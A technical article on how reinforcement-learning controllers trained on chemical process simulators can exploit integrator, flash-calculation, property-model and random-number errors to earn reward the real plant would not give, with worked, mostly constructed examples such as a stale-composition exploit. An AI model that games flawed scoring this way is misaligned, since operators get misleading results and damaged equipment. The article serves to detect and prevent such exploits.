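# How learned control policies can exploit numerical and thermodynamic errors in process simulators

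## What a process simulator computes and how its errors become reward

A process simulator is software that computes the flows, temperatures, pressures and compositions in a chemical plant from material and energy balances and models of how the chemicals behave. Dynamic simulators compute how these quantities change over time, and engineers use them to test control schemes and rehearse start-ups. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have also begun to train controllers on simulated processes by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to control actions.

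Trial and error on a working plant is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most training takes place in simulation. The reward is then calculated from the simulator's output, including any errors in it. If the simulator overestimates how much product a pattern of valve movements would yield in a real vessel, training will favour that pattern. The error may lie in the algorithm that steps the simulation through time, in the calculation of which phases exist, or in a property model used outside the range of its data. Robotics researchers have documented policies that exploit simulator errors, but process engineers have written much less about the problem.

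### One time step in a heated drum

Take a flash drum, a closed vessel in which a heated liquid mixture partly boils. Feed enters, vapour leaves at the top, liquid leaves at the bottom, and a heater supplies energy. Lima, Castier and Biscaia (2008), in *Differential-Algebraic Approach to Dynamic Simulations of Flash Drums*, simulated such a drum with six light hydrocarbons in roughly the proportions of liquefied petroleum gas. Their model starts from two balances:

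$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = F z_i - L x_i - G y_i, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = \dot H_F - \dot H_L - \dot H_G + \dot Q$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of moles of component $i$ in the drum, and $F$, $L$ and $G$ are the molar flows of feed, liquid product and vapour product. The mole fractions of component $i$ in those three streams are $z_i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$. $U$ is the internal energy of the contents, each $\dot H$ is the energy a stream carries, and $\dot Q$ is the heat load. A controller acts on the drum through $\dot Q$, $L$ and $G$.

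The integrator is the algorithm that advances $N_i$ and $U$ from one time step to the next. The simplest one, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the current value. This is exact only if the rate stays constant during the step. Better integrators estimate their own error and shorten the step whenever the estimate exceeds a tolerance set by the user.

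The integrator gives new values for the energy and the mole numbers, while the volume of the drum stays fixed. The software must then find the temperature, the pressure and the split between liquid and vapour, because the next round of balances depends on $x_i$, $y_i$ and the enthalpy flows. It does this with a flash calculation, which determines which phases exist at given conditions, in what amounts and with what compositions. *A Novel Perspective Process Simulation Framework Based on Automatic Differentiation* (2023) describes the flash as central to almost all process simulation.

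The most familiar version of the flash calculation takes temperature and pressure as given, and Lima and colleagues use it for the feed stream. The algorithm starts with an estimate of each component's ratio $K_i = y_i/x_i$, its mole fraction in the vapour divided by its mole fraction in the liquid. It uses these ratios to compute the amounts and compositions of both phases, then computes each component's fugacity in each phase, a measure of its tendency to escape from that phase. It corrects the ratios and repeats until each component has the same fugacity in both phases.

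The problem is harder inside the drum, because the balances give energy, volume and mole numbers instead of temperature and pressure. Engineers call this the UVN flash. At equilibrium, the energies of the phases add up to $U$, the phases have equal pressure, and each component has the same fugacity in every phase. Lima and colleagues combine these conditions with the balances and the equation of state for each phase, and count $(p+1)(c+2)$ equations for $p$ phases and $c$ components, or 24 for six hydrocarbons in two phases. Even a steady-state model grows quickly with more physical detail. The ethanol–water flash unit in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) has only two components and a constant temperature, but needs 28 equations, including some for the geometry of the vessel.

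Every pass through the flash calls the property package, the set of models and fitted parameters that supplies densities, enthalpies and phase equilibria. For the hydrocarbon drum, the core of the package is an equation of state, a formula linking pressure, volume and temperature from which the other properties follow. For a mixture such as ethanol and water, engineers more often describe the liquid with an activity-coefficient model, which is fitted to capture how far the liquid departs from ideal behaviour. These formulas return a number for almost any input. Lima and colleagues warn that equations of state can give negative pressures and negative fugacity coefficients, which have no physical meaning, at some values of temperature, volume and composition.

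Finally, the simulator checks whether the number of phases is still right. *Dynamic simulation of flash drums using rigorous physical property calculations* (Gonçalves, Castier and Araújo, 2007) deletes a phase when its amount falls below $10^{-6}$ and adds its contents to the other phase. It uses a phase stability test to decide whether a new phase should appear. A mixture at fixed temperature and pressure minimises its Gibbs energy, so the test checks that no other split of the mixture has a lower Gibbs energy than the one found. The compositions and enthalpies then go back into the balances, and the next step begins.

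This usually works well. In the drum simulated by Gonçalves and colleagues, the flash usually converged in one to three iterations, but it took four to eight near the point where a phase appears or vanishes. An older scheme, which iterated on the logarithms of temperature and phase volume, often failed to converge there. Some of their Newton steps (Newton's method is the standard iteration for nonlinear equations) gave negative volumes or mole numbers, and the program had to shorten them. They also closed the drum, varied the heat load periodically, and found that every variable returned to its starting value after each cycle, even though the liquid vanished and reappeared. An integrator that created energy would have failed this test, and such errors once gave free energy to simulated swimmers evolved in a physics engine.

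### Why the equations are stiff and partly algebraic

A system of equations is stiff when it combines very fast and very slow changes. In a drum, pressure can respond to a vapour valve within seconds while composition drifts over an hour. If a pressure disturbance decays with a time constant $\tau$ of one second, Euler's method multiplies it by $(1 - h/\tau)$ in each step of length $h$. With $h$ above two seconds, this factor is below −1, and the computed pressure swings with growing amplitude long after the real pressure has settled. Keeping Euler's method stable over eight simulated hours would take at least 14,400 steps, nearly all of them after the disturbance has died out. An implicit method evaluates the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the beginning. The factor becomes $1/(1 + h/\tau)$, which shrinks the disturbance for any step length, but each step requires solving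 a set of nonlinear equations. With long steps, an implicit method is stable but can still flatten a fast pressure peak that a real drum would show.

The exchange of molecules between liquid and vapour is often faster still. Most drum models assume that the phases are in equilibrium at every instant, and so replace this fast process with an algebraic equation, which contains no time derivative. This produces a differential-algebraic system, in which the balances determine how the state changes and the equilibrium conditions restrict which states are possible. The index measures the difficulty of such a system. *A Non-equilibrium Approach to Model Flash Dynamics with Interface Transport* (Romo-Hernandez, Hudon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the number of times one must differentiate the algebraic constraints to turn the whole system into ordinary differential equations.

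Small changes in the specification can alter the index. When Lima and colleagues specified both outflows, the drum had index 1, and two standard solvers could handle it. When they fixed the pressure and left the vapour flow unknown, the index rose to 2 and only one of the solvers worked. Gonçalves and colleagues tried a general-purpose MATLAB solver, but it reported an index above one and failed. They went back to solving the flash separately at each step, and got the same results with two different integrators for the balances.

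That agreement is evidence that neither integrator distorted the results on the trajectories tested. A policy in training will visit other trajectories, including some that no engineer would think to try.

### Reinforcement learning on a simulated plant

In reinforcement learning, the policy reads the state of the plant at each time step and chooses an action, such as a new heater setting. The simulator computes the next state, and a formula turns that state into a reward, the score for the step. An episode is one run from a starting state to a fixed end. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

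*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides an open-source set of simulated processes for this purpose. One is a stirred reactor in which the policy sets the temperature of the cooling water. An episode lasts 25 simulated minutes in 60 steps, and each training run is limited to 50,000 steps, or a little over 800 episodes. The reward is the negative squared distance between the state and its target, with an optional penalty for abrupt control moves. It uses the state that the integrator has computed for the end of the step, so it does not distinguish a concentration that a real reactor would reach from one produced by a numerical error.

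The step budget also tempts people to trade accuracy for speed. A drum simulation with rigorous properties took Lima and colleagues up to a minute on a 2008 desktop computer. Someone running hundreds or thousands of episodes has good reason to lengthen the time step, loosen the tolerance or replace a slow flash calculation with a fast one.

### Three faults that look alike

A policy may perform very well in simulation but poorly in the engineer's judgement because the reward is badly written, the plant model is wrong, or the calculation contains an error. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. The drum examples that follow are made up for illustration.

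Suppose the reward increases with every mole of vapour, whatever its composition. The policy turns up the heater and boils off nearly everything, including the heavy components. The simulator has computed this correctly, and a real drum under the same policy would produce the same high return, so the reward needs to be changed.

Errors can also come from the plant model itself, and shorter time steps and tighter tolerances do not fix these, because they only make the solution of the wrong equations more accurate. The drum models above assume equilibrium between the phases at every instant. Romo-Hernandez and colleagues drop that assumption for the bulk of the liquid and the vapour, which may then differ in temperature and exchange material at a finite rate. If the real drum boils slowly, a policy that pulses the heater could produce vapour in the equilibrium model that the real drum would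 produce late or not at all. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertain parameters in a model of the right form from doubt about the form itself. A 10% error in a heat-transfer coefficient is an example of the first, and the equilibrium assumption is an example of the second.

A simulator artifact is behaviour that the numerical method or the property calculation produces and the real plant would not show. For example, if the flash calculation fails to converge close to the boiling point, the software might reuse the last vapour composition it found. A policy could bring the drum to that point while the vapour is pure and hold it there. It would keep receiving reward because the recorded purity would stay the same as the drum's contents drifted. A policy has found an exploit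 when its high simulated return depends on an artifact. This exploit depends on how the software handles failure, and some training set-ups subtract a penalty for failed simulations instead of reusing old values.

A useful test is to replay the recorded actions with one numerical setting changed, for example with a tighter tolerance or a different flash algorithm. The return should fall sharply if it came from the frozen vapour composition, but it will not change if it came from the badly written reward or the equilibrium assumption.

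Property errors have features of both categories. If a policy drives the drum to a pressure outside the range used to fit the equation of state, the software may solve the equation perfectly and still return a worthless density. Tighter tolerances will not reveal the error, so in that respect it resembles a wrong plant model. It counts as an artifact because the equation was adequate within its fitted range and the policy moved the calculation outside it. Detecting it requires comparing the result with a different property model or with measurements.

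### How maximisation selects for favourable error

Write $\pi$ for a policy, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for its return in the simulator and $J_{\text{plant}}(\pi)$ for the return the same policy would earn in the plant. Then

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{plant}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the error. It collects the effects of a wrong plant model and of simulator artifacts. A badly written reward contributes nothing to it, since it pays out equally on both sides. The error depends on the policy because different policies take the plant to different states, and the simulator is more accurate in some states than in others.

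Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest simulated return and $\pi^*$ the one that would do best in the plant. Since $J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)$ is at least $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)$, rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_{\text{plant}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{plant}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

The error is therefore at least as favourable to the winning policy as to the policy that would have done best on the plant, and the difference between the two errors is at least the plant return lost by choosing the winner. This holds without any assumption about probability. It also follows that if the error never exceeds $b$ in either direction, the loss cannot exceed $2b$.

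With a little probability one can say how large the overrating tends to be. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, all equally good in the plant, and that the simulator misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Picking the best-looking policy then means picking the largest of 1,000 errors. For $n$ standard normal draws, the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected maximum as

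$$E_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x)\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the normal curve. For $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to about 3.2. On average, then, the chosen policy looks $3.2\,s$ better than it is, although the simulator is right on average about every single policy. The same calculation with three options gives 0.85, which is the example that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler used in 2006 when they named the effect the optimizer's curse; the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the passage.

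The normal distribution is assumed only for convenience. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which in this setting implies that the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, since a clearly superior option is chosen whatever the errors. In process control, this suggests that the danger grows late in training, when many policies hold the target almost equally well and the error term has more influence on which one ranks highest.

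Real training differs from the example in ways that have opposite effects on overrating. Similar policies visit similar states and share most of their error, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the expected overrating would fall by half, to $1.6\,s$. The example also selects blindly, which is a weak way to find large errors. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected maximum at 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws and at only 6.4 for ten billion.

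Many training algorithms, rather than drawing policies at random, estimate the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the simulated return, and change the policy accordingly. This direction is the sum of two slopes, one from the plant return and one from the error, and the algorithm cannot separate them. The correlation that made the problem milder in the example is a hazard here, because an algorithm can increase the error step by step when it varies smoothly from one policy to the next. Simulator artifacts also have little in common with normal noise. A flash calculation may be accurate to six digits over most of the operating range and badly wrong in one narrow strip. A thousand random policies might all miss the strip, leaving no sign of it in their returns, while a policy that entered it once during training could learn to stay there.

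Running more episodes does little to stop a policy from exploiting solver errors. Averaging over episodes reduces the scatter from random disturbances and measurement noise, but a deterministic solver repeats the same error whenever the policy takes the same actions from the same state.

Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, introduced this problem to reinforcement learning as "simulation optimisation bias". They describe a robot's policy search exploiting the modelling errors of a slightly faulty simulator so heavily that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. They credit the idea to optimisation research, where Hobbs and Hepenstal had proved that linear programs are optimistically biased when their objective coefficients contain errors, and where researchers in the 1990s called a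 version of the concept the "optimality gap".

The formal definition in Muratore and colleagues is that gap:

$$G(\theta_c) = \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta_c,\xi)]$$

$\theta_c$ stands for the parameters of the candidate policy, and $\xi$ for physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, that vary randomly between copies of the simulator. To estimate $G$, the algorithm trains a candidate on one batch of simulators and reference policies on fresh batches, then measures how much better each reference does than the candidate on the reference's own batch. Training stops once an upper confidence bound on the average difference falls below a chosen threshold.

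This gap differs from the overrating in the example. With 1,000 equally good policies, the overrating is $3.2\,s$ but the gap is zero, because no better choice existed. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for randomised experiments, between how far the winner's estimate lies above its own true value and how much was lost by not picking the true best. For a plant operator, the gap means lost money or broken equipment. The overrating matters because it makes a poor policy look ready for use.

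$G$ is also limited in what it can detect because it compares a policy with the best one for the whole family of randomised simulators, not for the real machine. Drawing new heat-transfer coefficients for a simulated drum changes the plant model in each copy but not the integrator, the flash algorithm or the tolerances. If all the copies share the same numerical fault, a policy that exploits it can do well in every one of them, and the estimated gap will be small.

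## Time-step errors in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark and commercial dynamic simulators

Control engineers have tested their methods on the Tennessee Eastman process since 1993, when Downs and Vogel published it as a computer model based on a real chemical plant. Four reactants form two main products in a reactor. A condenser, a separator and a stripper recover the products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. A controller reads 41 measurements and sets 12 manipulated variables, most of them valve positions.

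An error in a benchmark this popular can affect many studies. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015), in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, reported such an error in the MATLAB version, whose results changed with the solver (MATLAB's term for the integrator).

### Three solvers, three sets of disturbances

Bathelt and colleagues ran the plant open loop, with no controller responding to the measurements, and changed only the solver between runs. They switched on random disturbances in the reactor's cooling-water temperature and in the composition of one feed stream. The cooling-water valve followed a fixed ramp of −8% per hour, which kept the reactor pressure below its 3,000 kPa shutdown limit for as long as possible.

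In one comparison, three solvers gave clearly different reactor temperatures and pressures within about an hour of simulated time. Euler's method, which evaluates the rates of change once per step, and the Bogacki–Shampine method, which evaluates them three times and combines the results, both took steps of 1 second. The Dormand–Prince method, which uses about six evaluations per step and also estimates its own error from them to adjust the step length, took steps of at most 1 second. Changing the step length had the same effect as changing the solver.

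The disagreement between the three solvers must have come from the disturbances, although it looks like integration error. When Bathelt and colleagues switched the disturbances off, the solvers' results agreed, so all three were solving the plant's equations well enough. Euler's method was close to its limit, however, since steps longer than about 1 second could make the simulation numerically unstable.

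The model represents each disturbance as a polynomial in time and periodically computes new coefficients from random numbers. The random numbers for measurement noise came from the same generator, and the program drew new noise every time the solver called the model's main function, including the extra calls inside a step. Suppose new coefficients are due after 100 one-second steps. By then, the noise has used 100 batches of random numbers if the solver makes one call per step, or 300 if it makes three. The generator has reached a different point in its sequence, so the plant receives a different disturbance.

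The paper's run times fit this explanation. Simulating 15 hours with the original code took 3.2 seconds using Euler, 9.3 using Bogacki–Shampine and 19.9 using Dormand–Prince, close to the 1:3:6 ratio of their evaluations per step.

Downs and Vogel intended the main function to run once per cycle, but MATLAB's simulation loop calls it more often. Bathelt and colleagues therefore do not consider this a bug in the usual sense. They add that earlier results remain correct because the physical and chemical model is unaffected. That is fair for a single run, which still shows how the plant would respond to some plausible disturbance. Comparisons between controllers are less reliable, because with the original code and a variable-step solver, two controllers may face different disturbances even when they are tested with the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

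The revised code keeps separate generator states for noise and disturbances, but this did not fully solve the problem. Two disturbances could need new coefficients within the same step, and different solvers could then update them in a different order. Bathelt and colleagues made the program apply the updates in the order they fell due, and all three solvers then gave the same results. In another field, *MUTACO* (2026), which presents a method for matching the responses of noisy nonlinear systems, also isolates its random streams so that one numerical operation cannot change the random numbers used by another.

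The revised model applies the correction only if the user switches it on. A setting called the model structure flag must include the values 32, for separate generator states, and 64, for solver-independent disturbances. Bathelt and colleagues set the flag to 96, the sum of the two. With the flag at 0, the program runs faster than the original but generates disturbances in the same way.

Several later studies use the revision. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) tested a learned controller on a modified copy, and *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) combined ten copies into a monitoring problem with 300 variables. Copies of the original model could not run in the same MATLAB simulation because they stored process data in the same place and overwrote each other's values. Reinforcement learning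 often uses many copies of a simulator at once, so the overwriting could have corrupted training unless each copy ran as a separate program.

### Could a policy influence its own disturbances?

No known published study shows a policy exploiting the random-number fault. The exploit described here is inferred from how the original code works.

A variable-step solver shortens its steps when the plant changes quickly. If a policy moves a valve sharply, the solver calls the model more often, which advances the random-number generator further and changes the next disturbance. With a fixed seed, the same actions always lead to the same disturbances, so training reinforces actions that happen to be followed by mild ones. A brief valve movement with no chemical purpose could raise the return by replacing a large swing in cooling-water temperature with a small one.

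The policy could not adjust the disturbances gradually in this way, because a single extra call produces an unrelated set of coefficients and gives gradient-based training no useful gradient. Selection between policies is more likely to exploit the disturbances. Engineers often save the policy at intervals during training and keep the version with the highest score. If each version triggers its own disturbances, its score depends partly on luck, and the highest score tends to overstate how good that version is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The inflated score would look trustworthy because the same policy, seed and solver would reproduce it exactly.

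This exploit needs the old disturbance code, a solver whose number of calls depends on the plant's behaviour, and a seed that repeats. With a fixed-step solver, the policy might still memorise the disturbances, but it could not change them. Using a new seed for every episode also removes most of the benefit, because actions that are lucky with one seed have no special advantage with the next. *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, for example, includes 500 differently seeded simulations of each of 28 faults. If a policy were chosen for its average score over hundreds of seeds, luck would have little effect on the choice.

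The solver comparison in the 2015 paper could not show how measurement noise affects the plant under a learned policy, because in an open-loop run noise changes the recorded measurements but never reaches the valves. A learned policy acts on those measurements, so if the number of noise draws still depends on the solver, the policy will receive different noise under different solvers and the plant will follow a different path even though the disturbances are identical. Anyone comparing solvers with a policy in control should therefore check the noise sequence too, or switch the noise off, which the revised model allows.

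The old code also complicates the replay test, in which an engineer repeats recorded actions with one numerical setting changed. Tightening the tolerance changes the number of calls to the random number generator, which changes the disturbances, so the return may change even if the policy isn't exploiting a numerical error. The engineer has to separate the random streams before running the test.

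### Step length, stability and tolerance

The 1-second limit on Euler's method comes from the plant's equations, not from the random numbers. The ordinary Euler method is called explicit because it uses only the rate of change at the start of the step, while implicit Euler uses the rate at the end. The table compares the fraction of a decaying disturbance that remains after one explicit step, $1 - h/\tau$, and one implicit step, $1/(1 + h/\tau)$, with the true fraction, $e^{-h/\tau}$. Here $h$ is the step length and $\tau$ is the time constant.

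| Step length divided by time constant | True factor | Explicit Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | −1.50 | 0.29 |

For a simple exponential decay, explicit Euler becomes unstable when the time step is more than twice the time constant. At 2.5 times the time constant, a pressure error of 1 kPa grows to 58 kPa in ten steps. If the Tennessee Eastman model becomes unstable at time steps just above 1 second, and a decay of this kind is the cause, its fastest part has a time constant of about half a second.

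Stable results can also be wrong in a direction that favours a policy. With short steps, explicit Euler makes disturbances die away slightly too fast, so a policy rewarded for quick recovery looks better than it is. When the ratio of step length to time constant is 1.5, the computed pressure jumps to the other side of its target, although the real pressure would approach the target from one side. Implicit Euler makes disturbances die away too slowly. At a ratio of 2.5, it leaves about three and a half times as much of the disturbance as it should, which would favour a policy rewarded for prolonging a temporary rise in output. For an undamped oscillator, explicit Euler adds energy at every step, however short the step is.

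Variable-step solvers limit such errors through the tolerance. They often estimate the error in a step by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and the estimate must stay below a limit such as

$$\text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |y|$$

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the variable's size. *Dynamic Simulation*, part of the documentation for the open-source process simulator QSDsan, advises users to tighten the tolerances if a trajectory looks jagged and to loosen them for more speed.

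The limit applies to each step, so errors can build up over a long run. It also doesn't depend on how the reward uses the variable. A relative tolerance of 0.001, with a negligible absolute tolerance, allows an error of almost 0.001 in a purity of about 0.95. A true purity of 0.9495 could therefore appear as 0.9503. That difference matters if the product earns its full price only at 0.95 or above, even though nobody would notice it on a graph.

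A more accurate integrator can run as fast as a crude one. On the revised Tennessee Eastman model, Euler's method with 1-second steps took 1.84 seconds to simulate 15 hours. Dormand–Prince took 1.83 seconds in a test by Bathelt and colleagues that allowed steps of up to 0.1 hours. A policy that changes the valves every few seconds would remove much of the benefit of long steps, because the solver would have to stop at each change.

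### How commercial simulators advance time

HSC Sim, a simulator from the Finnish engineering company Metso, has tools for minerals processing and metallurgy. Its manual, *Sim Dynamic Simulations* (Hietala, Mäenpää and colleagues, 2025), gives the explicit Euler formula and states that the method is accurate enough for most industrial applications. HSC Sim uses it for tanks, the parts of the model that store mass and energy. For reactions, the software can divide each time step into as many sub-steps as the user requests and apply Euler, Heun or Runge–Kutta formulas to each. Heun and Runge–Kutta methods, like Bogacki–Shampine, evaluate the rates several times per step. More sub-steps make the reaction calculations more accurate, but material still enters and leaves the tank on the coarser step.

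SysCAD, another commercial simulator, gives users more choice. Its *Solver Methodology* lists Euler and second- and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods, with fixed or variable steps. It recommends steps of seconds for detailed control problems, while studies of long-term behaviour usually use minutes or hours. According to SysCAD's *Solver Setting*, the longest usable step depends on the flow rates, the volumes of the units and the timing of events.

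A policy can change flow rates and volumes, so a time step that is safe in normal operation may become unsafe during training. As a constructed example that does not describe any particular product, suppose a well-mixed vessel holds 100 kmol, with 2 kmol/s flowing in and out. Its composition has a time constant of $100/2 = 50$ seconds, so a 5-second Euler step is accurate enough. If the policy drains the vessel to 4 kmol and keeps the same flows, the time constant falls to 2 seconds and the ratio of step length to time constant rises to 2.5.

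Suppose the purity is 0.95 and the feed has a purity of 0.50. The next Euler step gives

$$0.95 + 2.5 \times (0.50 - 0.95) = -0.175$$

Purity must lie between 0 and 1, so a programmer might replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The next step from 0 gives 1.25, which becomes 1, and the step after that gives −0.25, which becomes 0. From then on the simulated purity alternates between 0 and 1, while the real purity would settle at 0.50. If the policy earns money only for purities of at least 0.95, it receives the full price half the time for material whose real purity is too low to sell.

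SysCAD checks the mass and energy balance and compares temperatures and pressures with the range covered by its species data. A balance check at every step would catch the error in the drained vessel, because each correction adds or removes 1 kmol of the valuable component. Checking only the totals over a long run could miss it, since the additions and removals cancel.

Recycle streams create another kind of temporary error. The simulator starts with an estimate of a recycle stream's contents, calculates around the loop and repeats until the result matches the estimate. SysCAD's *Solver Set up for Dynamic Projects* explains that if the loop does not converge within the permitted number of iterations, the software stores the error and uses it as a correction in later steps. This is a sensible compromise for a long simulation, but a reinforcement learning episode ends at a fixed time. If the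 final step overestimates production, the excess counts towards the policy's reward and is never corrected. A policy could in principle learn to disturb the recycle just before the episode ends, although no one has reported this.

AspenTech's HYSYS Dynamics saves time by recalculating pressures and flows most often, energy less often and compositions least often. This multi-rate approach makes sense because compositions usually change more slowly than pressures, and the flash calculations that accompany a composition update take a lot of computing time.

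Reports of trouble with these settings are hard to interpret. In the engineering forum thread *Dynamic Simulation Hysys*, marchese85 (2010) described a batch distillation simulation that was highly unstable and violated its material and energy balances at the default step size. Another user replied that the defaults are generally good enough and suggested checking the specifications first. The cause was never established, so the thread is weak evidence of an integrator error and no evidence of an exploit.

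### A vessel with an out-of-date composition

When a simulator uses half-second steps and updates the composition every tenth step, the recorded composition can be up to 5 seconds old.

Take the 100 kmol vessel again, with 2 kmol/s flowing in and out and a purity of 0.95. Immediately after a composition update, the feed purity drops to 0.50. If the contents are well mixed, the true purity $t$ seconds later is

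$$x(t) = 0.50 + 0.45\,e^{-t/50}$$

The valuable component's true mole fraction in the outflow falls to 0.907 after 5 seconds and averages 0.928 over that time, but the simulator still shows 0.95. During the 5 seconds, 10 kmol leave the vessel, and the simulator records 9.50 kmol of the valuable component in them instead of 9.28.

The effect of this error on revenue depends on how the reward is calculated from purity. If the price is 100 per kmol multiplied by the purity, the simulated revenue is 950 and the true revenue is 928, an error of 2.3%. If the price is instead 100 per kmol at a purity of 0.95 or more and zero below that, the simulated revenue is 1,000 and the true revenue is zero, because the real product falls below the threshold as soon as the poor feed arrives. Both calculations use the purity of the stream leaving the vessel. A plant that sells from a large, well-mixed product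 tank would lose less, because 10 kmol of slightly impure product might hardly change the tank's purity.

A material-balance check would not reveal the problem if the simulator is consistent. The simulator subtracts the 9.50 kmol it has recorded as leaving, adds 5 kmol from the feed and obtains a new purity of 0.905. The true value is 0.907, so the vessel now contains 0.22 kmol too little of the valuable component, which is exactly the excess in the product. The overall total is still correct, but the simulator has counted some of the component as product too early.

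The policy gains most if it switches to the poor feed just after an update. The full 5 seconds then remain before the next update, compared with an average of 2.5 seconds, or 5 kmol at the wrong price, for a switch at a random moment. The policy may not have to learn this timing. If it acts once a minute and compositions update every 5 seconds, its actions always fall at the same point in the update cycle. If the software applies each action just after an update, every change of feed gets the maximum delay.

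In this version the gain is small and hard to repeat. After the update, the purity is 0.905 and the reward stops. Even with perfectly pure feed, the vessel would need seven more updates, or 35 seconds, to get back above 0.95. The policy would gain most by switching to cheap feed in the last 5 seconds of an episode, when it no longer has to restore the purity. About 57,600 kmol pass through the vessel over eight simulated hours, so a gain on 10 kmol would barely affect training.

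A less careful update rule would allow a much larger exploit. Suppose the simulator samples the feed composition only at each update and applies that value to the whole of the previous 5 seconds. The policy can then supply cheap feed with a purity of 0.50 for nine half-second steps and good feed with a purity of 0.95 for the tenth, when the update occurs. The simulated vessel would stay at 0.95 indefinitely. The true average purity of the feed is 0.545, and after two minutes the purity in the real vessel would have fallen to about 0.58. The policy would earn the full price for product made almost entirely from cheap feed.

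Replaying the same actions while updating the composition at every half-second step would expose this exploit. The simulator would account for all the cheap feed, and the computed purity would also fall to about 0.58. In the more accurate simulator, the same change would cut the amount sold at the wrong price from 10 kmol to 1 kmol.

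## Convergence failures when an agent designs distillation columns in Aspen Plus

Time steps cause errors only in dynamic simulators. Engineers usually design plants with a steady-state simulator, which has no time steps and instead iterates to find one set of flows, temperatures and compositions that satisfies all the balances at once. The iteration can fail or end with a warning. Van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of Separation Processes with Reinforcement Learning*, connected a learning agent to such a simulator and counted how often each outcome occurred. Their agent designs equipment for steady operation and does not control a plant over time, so the study is relevant to solver failures during training but not directly to learned controllers.

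### The agent and its reward

The agent had to split a mixture of six light hydrocarbons, from ethane to pentane, into products at least 95 mol% pure. It used distillation columns, in which vapour rises and liquid runs down through a series of stages. The two exchange material on each stage, so light components collect at the top and heavy ones at the bottom. A condenser at the top liquefies the vapour and returns part of it to the column, while a reboiler at the bottom boils part of the liquid and returns the vapour.

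For each column the agent chose five settings:

- the number of stages, from 20 to 100
- the stage where the feed enters, between 20% and 80% of the way along the column
- the condenser pressure, from 0.5 to 30 bar
- the reflux ratio, from 1 to 20, which is the liquid returned at the top divided by the product drawn off there
- the boil-up ratio, from 1 to 20, which is the vapour returned at the bottom divided by the bottom product

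Aspen Plus, AspenTech's steady-state simulator, then solved the column with its RadFrac model, which treats each stage much like a small flash drum. With six components, the standard equations number 15 per stage, or 1,500 for a 100-stage column. The solver has to solve them together because each stage receives liquid from the stage above and vapour from the stage below. Afterwards the program gave the agent the largest stream that was still impure, and the agent either designed another column for it or left it as it was.

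The learning method, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of neural network. A critic estimates the return from a choice of settings, and an actor, which is the policy, learns to choose settings with high estimated returns. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying new settings.

The reward for a column was the yearly revenue from its two outlet streams, minus the column's yearly cost and any penalties. A stream earned revenue only if it reached 95 mol%. The penalty for an error in the flowsheet, the simulator's model of the connected equipment, was €10 million. Four nonsensical results carried a penalty of €5 million each: a condenser that adds heat, a reboiler that removes heat, a reboiler hotter than the steam meant to heat it, and a condenser too close in temperature to its cooling water. Some of these results also break the cost formulas. For instance, a condenser that adds heat gets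 a negative area, which the formula raises to a fractional power.

### Two training runs

Van Kalmthout and colleagues updated the agent's networks once per episode in their first run and four times per episode in their second. The percentages in the table are shares of simulator runs.

| | Standard settings | Four updates per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,151 | 9,405 |
| Duration | 194 hours | 161 hours |
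| Average profit per year | €384 million | €457 million |
| Best profit per year | €1,311 million | €856 million |
| Convergence errors | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Lost contact with Aspen Plus | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Converged with warnings | 23.8% | 35.4% |
| Converged without warnings | 76.0% | 64.4% |

Two designs built by hand and tuned with Aspen's optimisation tools outperformed every design the agent found. One placed four columns in a row and made €1,445 million a year, and the other used a branched arrangement and made €1,398 million. The agent's best design used eight columns and still left one large stream impure.

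These profits show no sign of a large exploit. The hand-built row of columns already sold the entire feed as product, for €1,552 million a year, so an agent with much higher revenue would probably have been selling material that did not exist. A smaller exploit could still raise the profit of a mediocre design, and comparing total profits would not reveal it.

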